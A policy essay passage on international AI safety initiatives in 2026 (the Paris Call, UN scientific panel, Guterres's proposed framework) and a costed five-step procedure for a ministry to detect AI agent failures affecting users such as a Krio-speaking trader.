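Government testers might catch the fault before release. National AI safety institutes, including Kenya's, have already tested agents together in several languages, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now exists to make methods and results easier to compare. But a joint test would reveal this fault only if it included Krio and a local payment service. Testing before release also doesn't give the trader anywhere to complain afterwards.

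**The Paris Call.** On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted the signing of a declaration on AI safety and security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Later counts are higher because the declaration stayed open to new signatures. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a company on the Canadian list. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

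Sierra Leone's signature gives its government a reason to raise the trader's case with the other signatories, but the declaration offers little for a case like hers. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and incidents involving control of AI. A misdirected payment is neither, though thousands of them, if counted, might qualify as an early sign of serious harm. More usefully for her, policymakers who signed accept that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when harm crosses borders. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

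Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued a separate call for control of the most advanced models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. This call has wider support, with signatures from 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November, but it has even less to do with problems such as a mistaken payment.

The General Assembly approved the UN panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries. The panel presents a yearly assessment at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July. The dialogue has widened participation. An earlier UN advisory report, Digital Watch's *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Guterres said that 111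 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue would learn of the trader's loss on its own. The panel reviews existing research, and acknowledges that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places. A delegate from Sierra Leone could tell the dialogue about a pattern of failed payments, but only if someone at home had recorded it.

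At Bridgetown, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that can't carry out the measures alone. Gill says countries can use it to build their own safety institutions, and that it will not be a treaty or regulation.

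Guterres also wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses. That could matter in low-adoption regions, where there are few serious cases to learn from. If another trader notices the wrong number before she confirms the payment, her near miss reveals the same fault without her losing any money.

A year is a short time to agree on a framework. UN member states adopted the scientific panel's terms of reference in August 2025 and took another six months to approve its members. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to finish the work. There is perhaps a 25% chance that member states agree on a framework by the end of November 2027, and about a 5% chance that they agree on one calling on developers to publish failures by country.

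The trader's best option is probably the mobile-money company's complaints desk, which already exists and likely has staff who speak Krio. But unless someone there asks whether an AI made the payment, the company will record it as an ordinary mistake.

### A procedure for choosing measures

A ministry in region B with $30,000 to spend could work through five steps.

1. **Estimate exposure.** Count sessions, and count the people about whom agents make decisions. Region B has 2 million sessions a year and, say, 50,000 benefit claimants whose files an agent reviews.
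2. **Estimate the detection rate.** Users notice 10% of failures and report 1% of those, so the rate is 0.1%.
3. **Find the cheapest missing link.** Compare what the same money would find at different points between a failure and a usable record.
4. **Check that someone can act on the findings.** Get the name of a person at the developer who will receive them, and agree how soon that person must reply.
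5. **Set a date to revise the plan.**

The third step needs the most arithmetic. Each measure below costs $30,000 a year.

| Measure | Failures found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about AI at existing complaints desks, in local languages | 10 | Misses failures that nobody notices |
| Auditing 15,000 random sessions | 3 | Most of the reading finds nothing |
| Auditing 15,000 sessions that the developer's monitor has flagged | About 150 | Needs the developer's help, and misses what the monitor misses |
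| Running 300 tests of tax filing | 6 | Finds nothing if the faults are elsewhere |

The first row assumes that people report 25% of the 40 failures they notice, up from 1%. Reading a session costs $2, and the monitor described earlier flags about a hundred sessions for every real failure. Each test costs $100. The 200 failures with local causes all occur among 10,000 tax filings, a failure rate of 2%.

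These counts exaggerate the advantage of auditing flagged sessions. The 150 failures might come from a dozen faults, while the six failed tests might reveal the one fault behind all 200 local failures. The ministry can also repeat the tests before each new version reaches users, which prevents failures rather than only finding them. Complaints desks are the only measure in the table that could take reports from benefit claimants who never used an agent. If the developer will share its flagged sessions, the ministry should probably begin with those. Otherwise, it should split the money between tests and complaints desks.

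A ministry that pays for access is well placed to set conditions. If it buys 100,000 subscriptions at $5 a month, it will spend $6 million a year, and the audit would cost 0.5% of that. The contract could require the developer to share flagged sessions, answer findings within 30 days, limit payments until the agent passes local tests, and stop the service if the government asks. It should also state how the developer will remove personal details because, according to the UN panel, developers have no common standard for analysing usage data privately. These conditions would be much harder to add once people depend on the service.

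If complaints desks work as assumed, reports in region B will rise from 0.4 to 10 a year even if the agent is no worse. The ministry should announce in advance that it expects this rise. Otherwise, when a newspaper reports a surge in AI failures, officials may be tempted to stop asking the question.

If sessions are doubling every year, the ministry should revise the plan at least annually, and sooner if sessions pass 3 million or the developer replaces the underlying model, since either could change which measure is cheapest. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. A ministry that started tests in January could bring its first results there.
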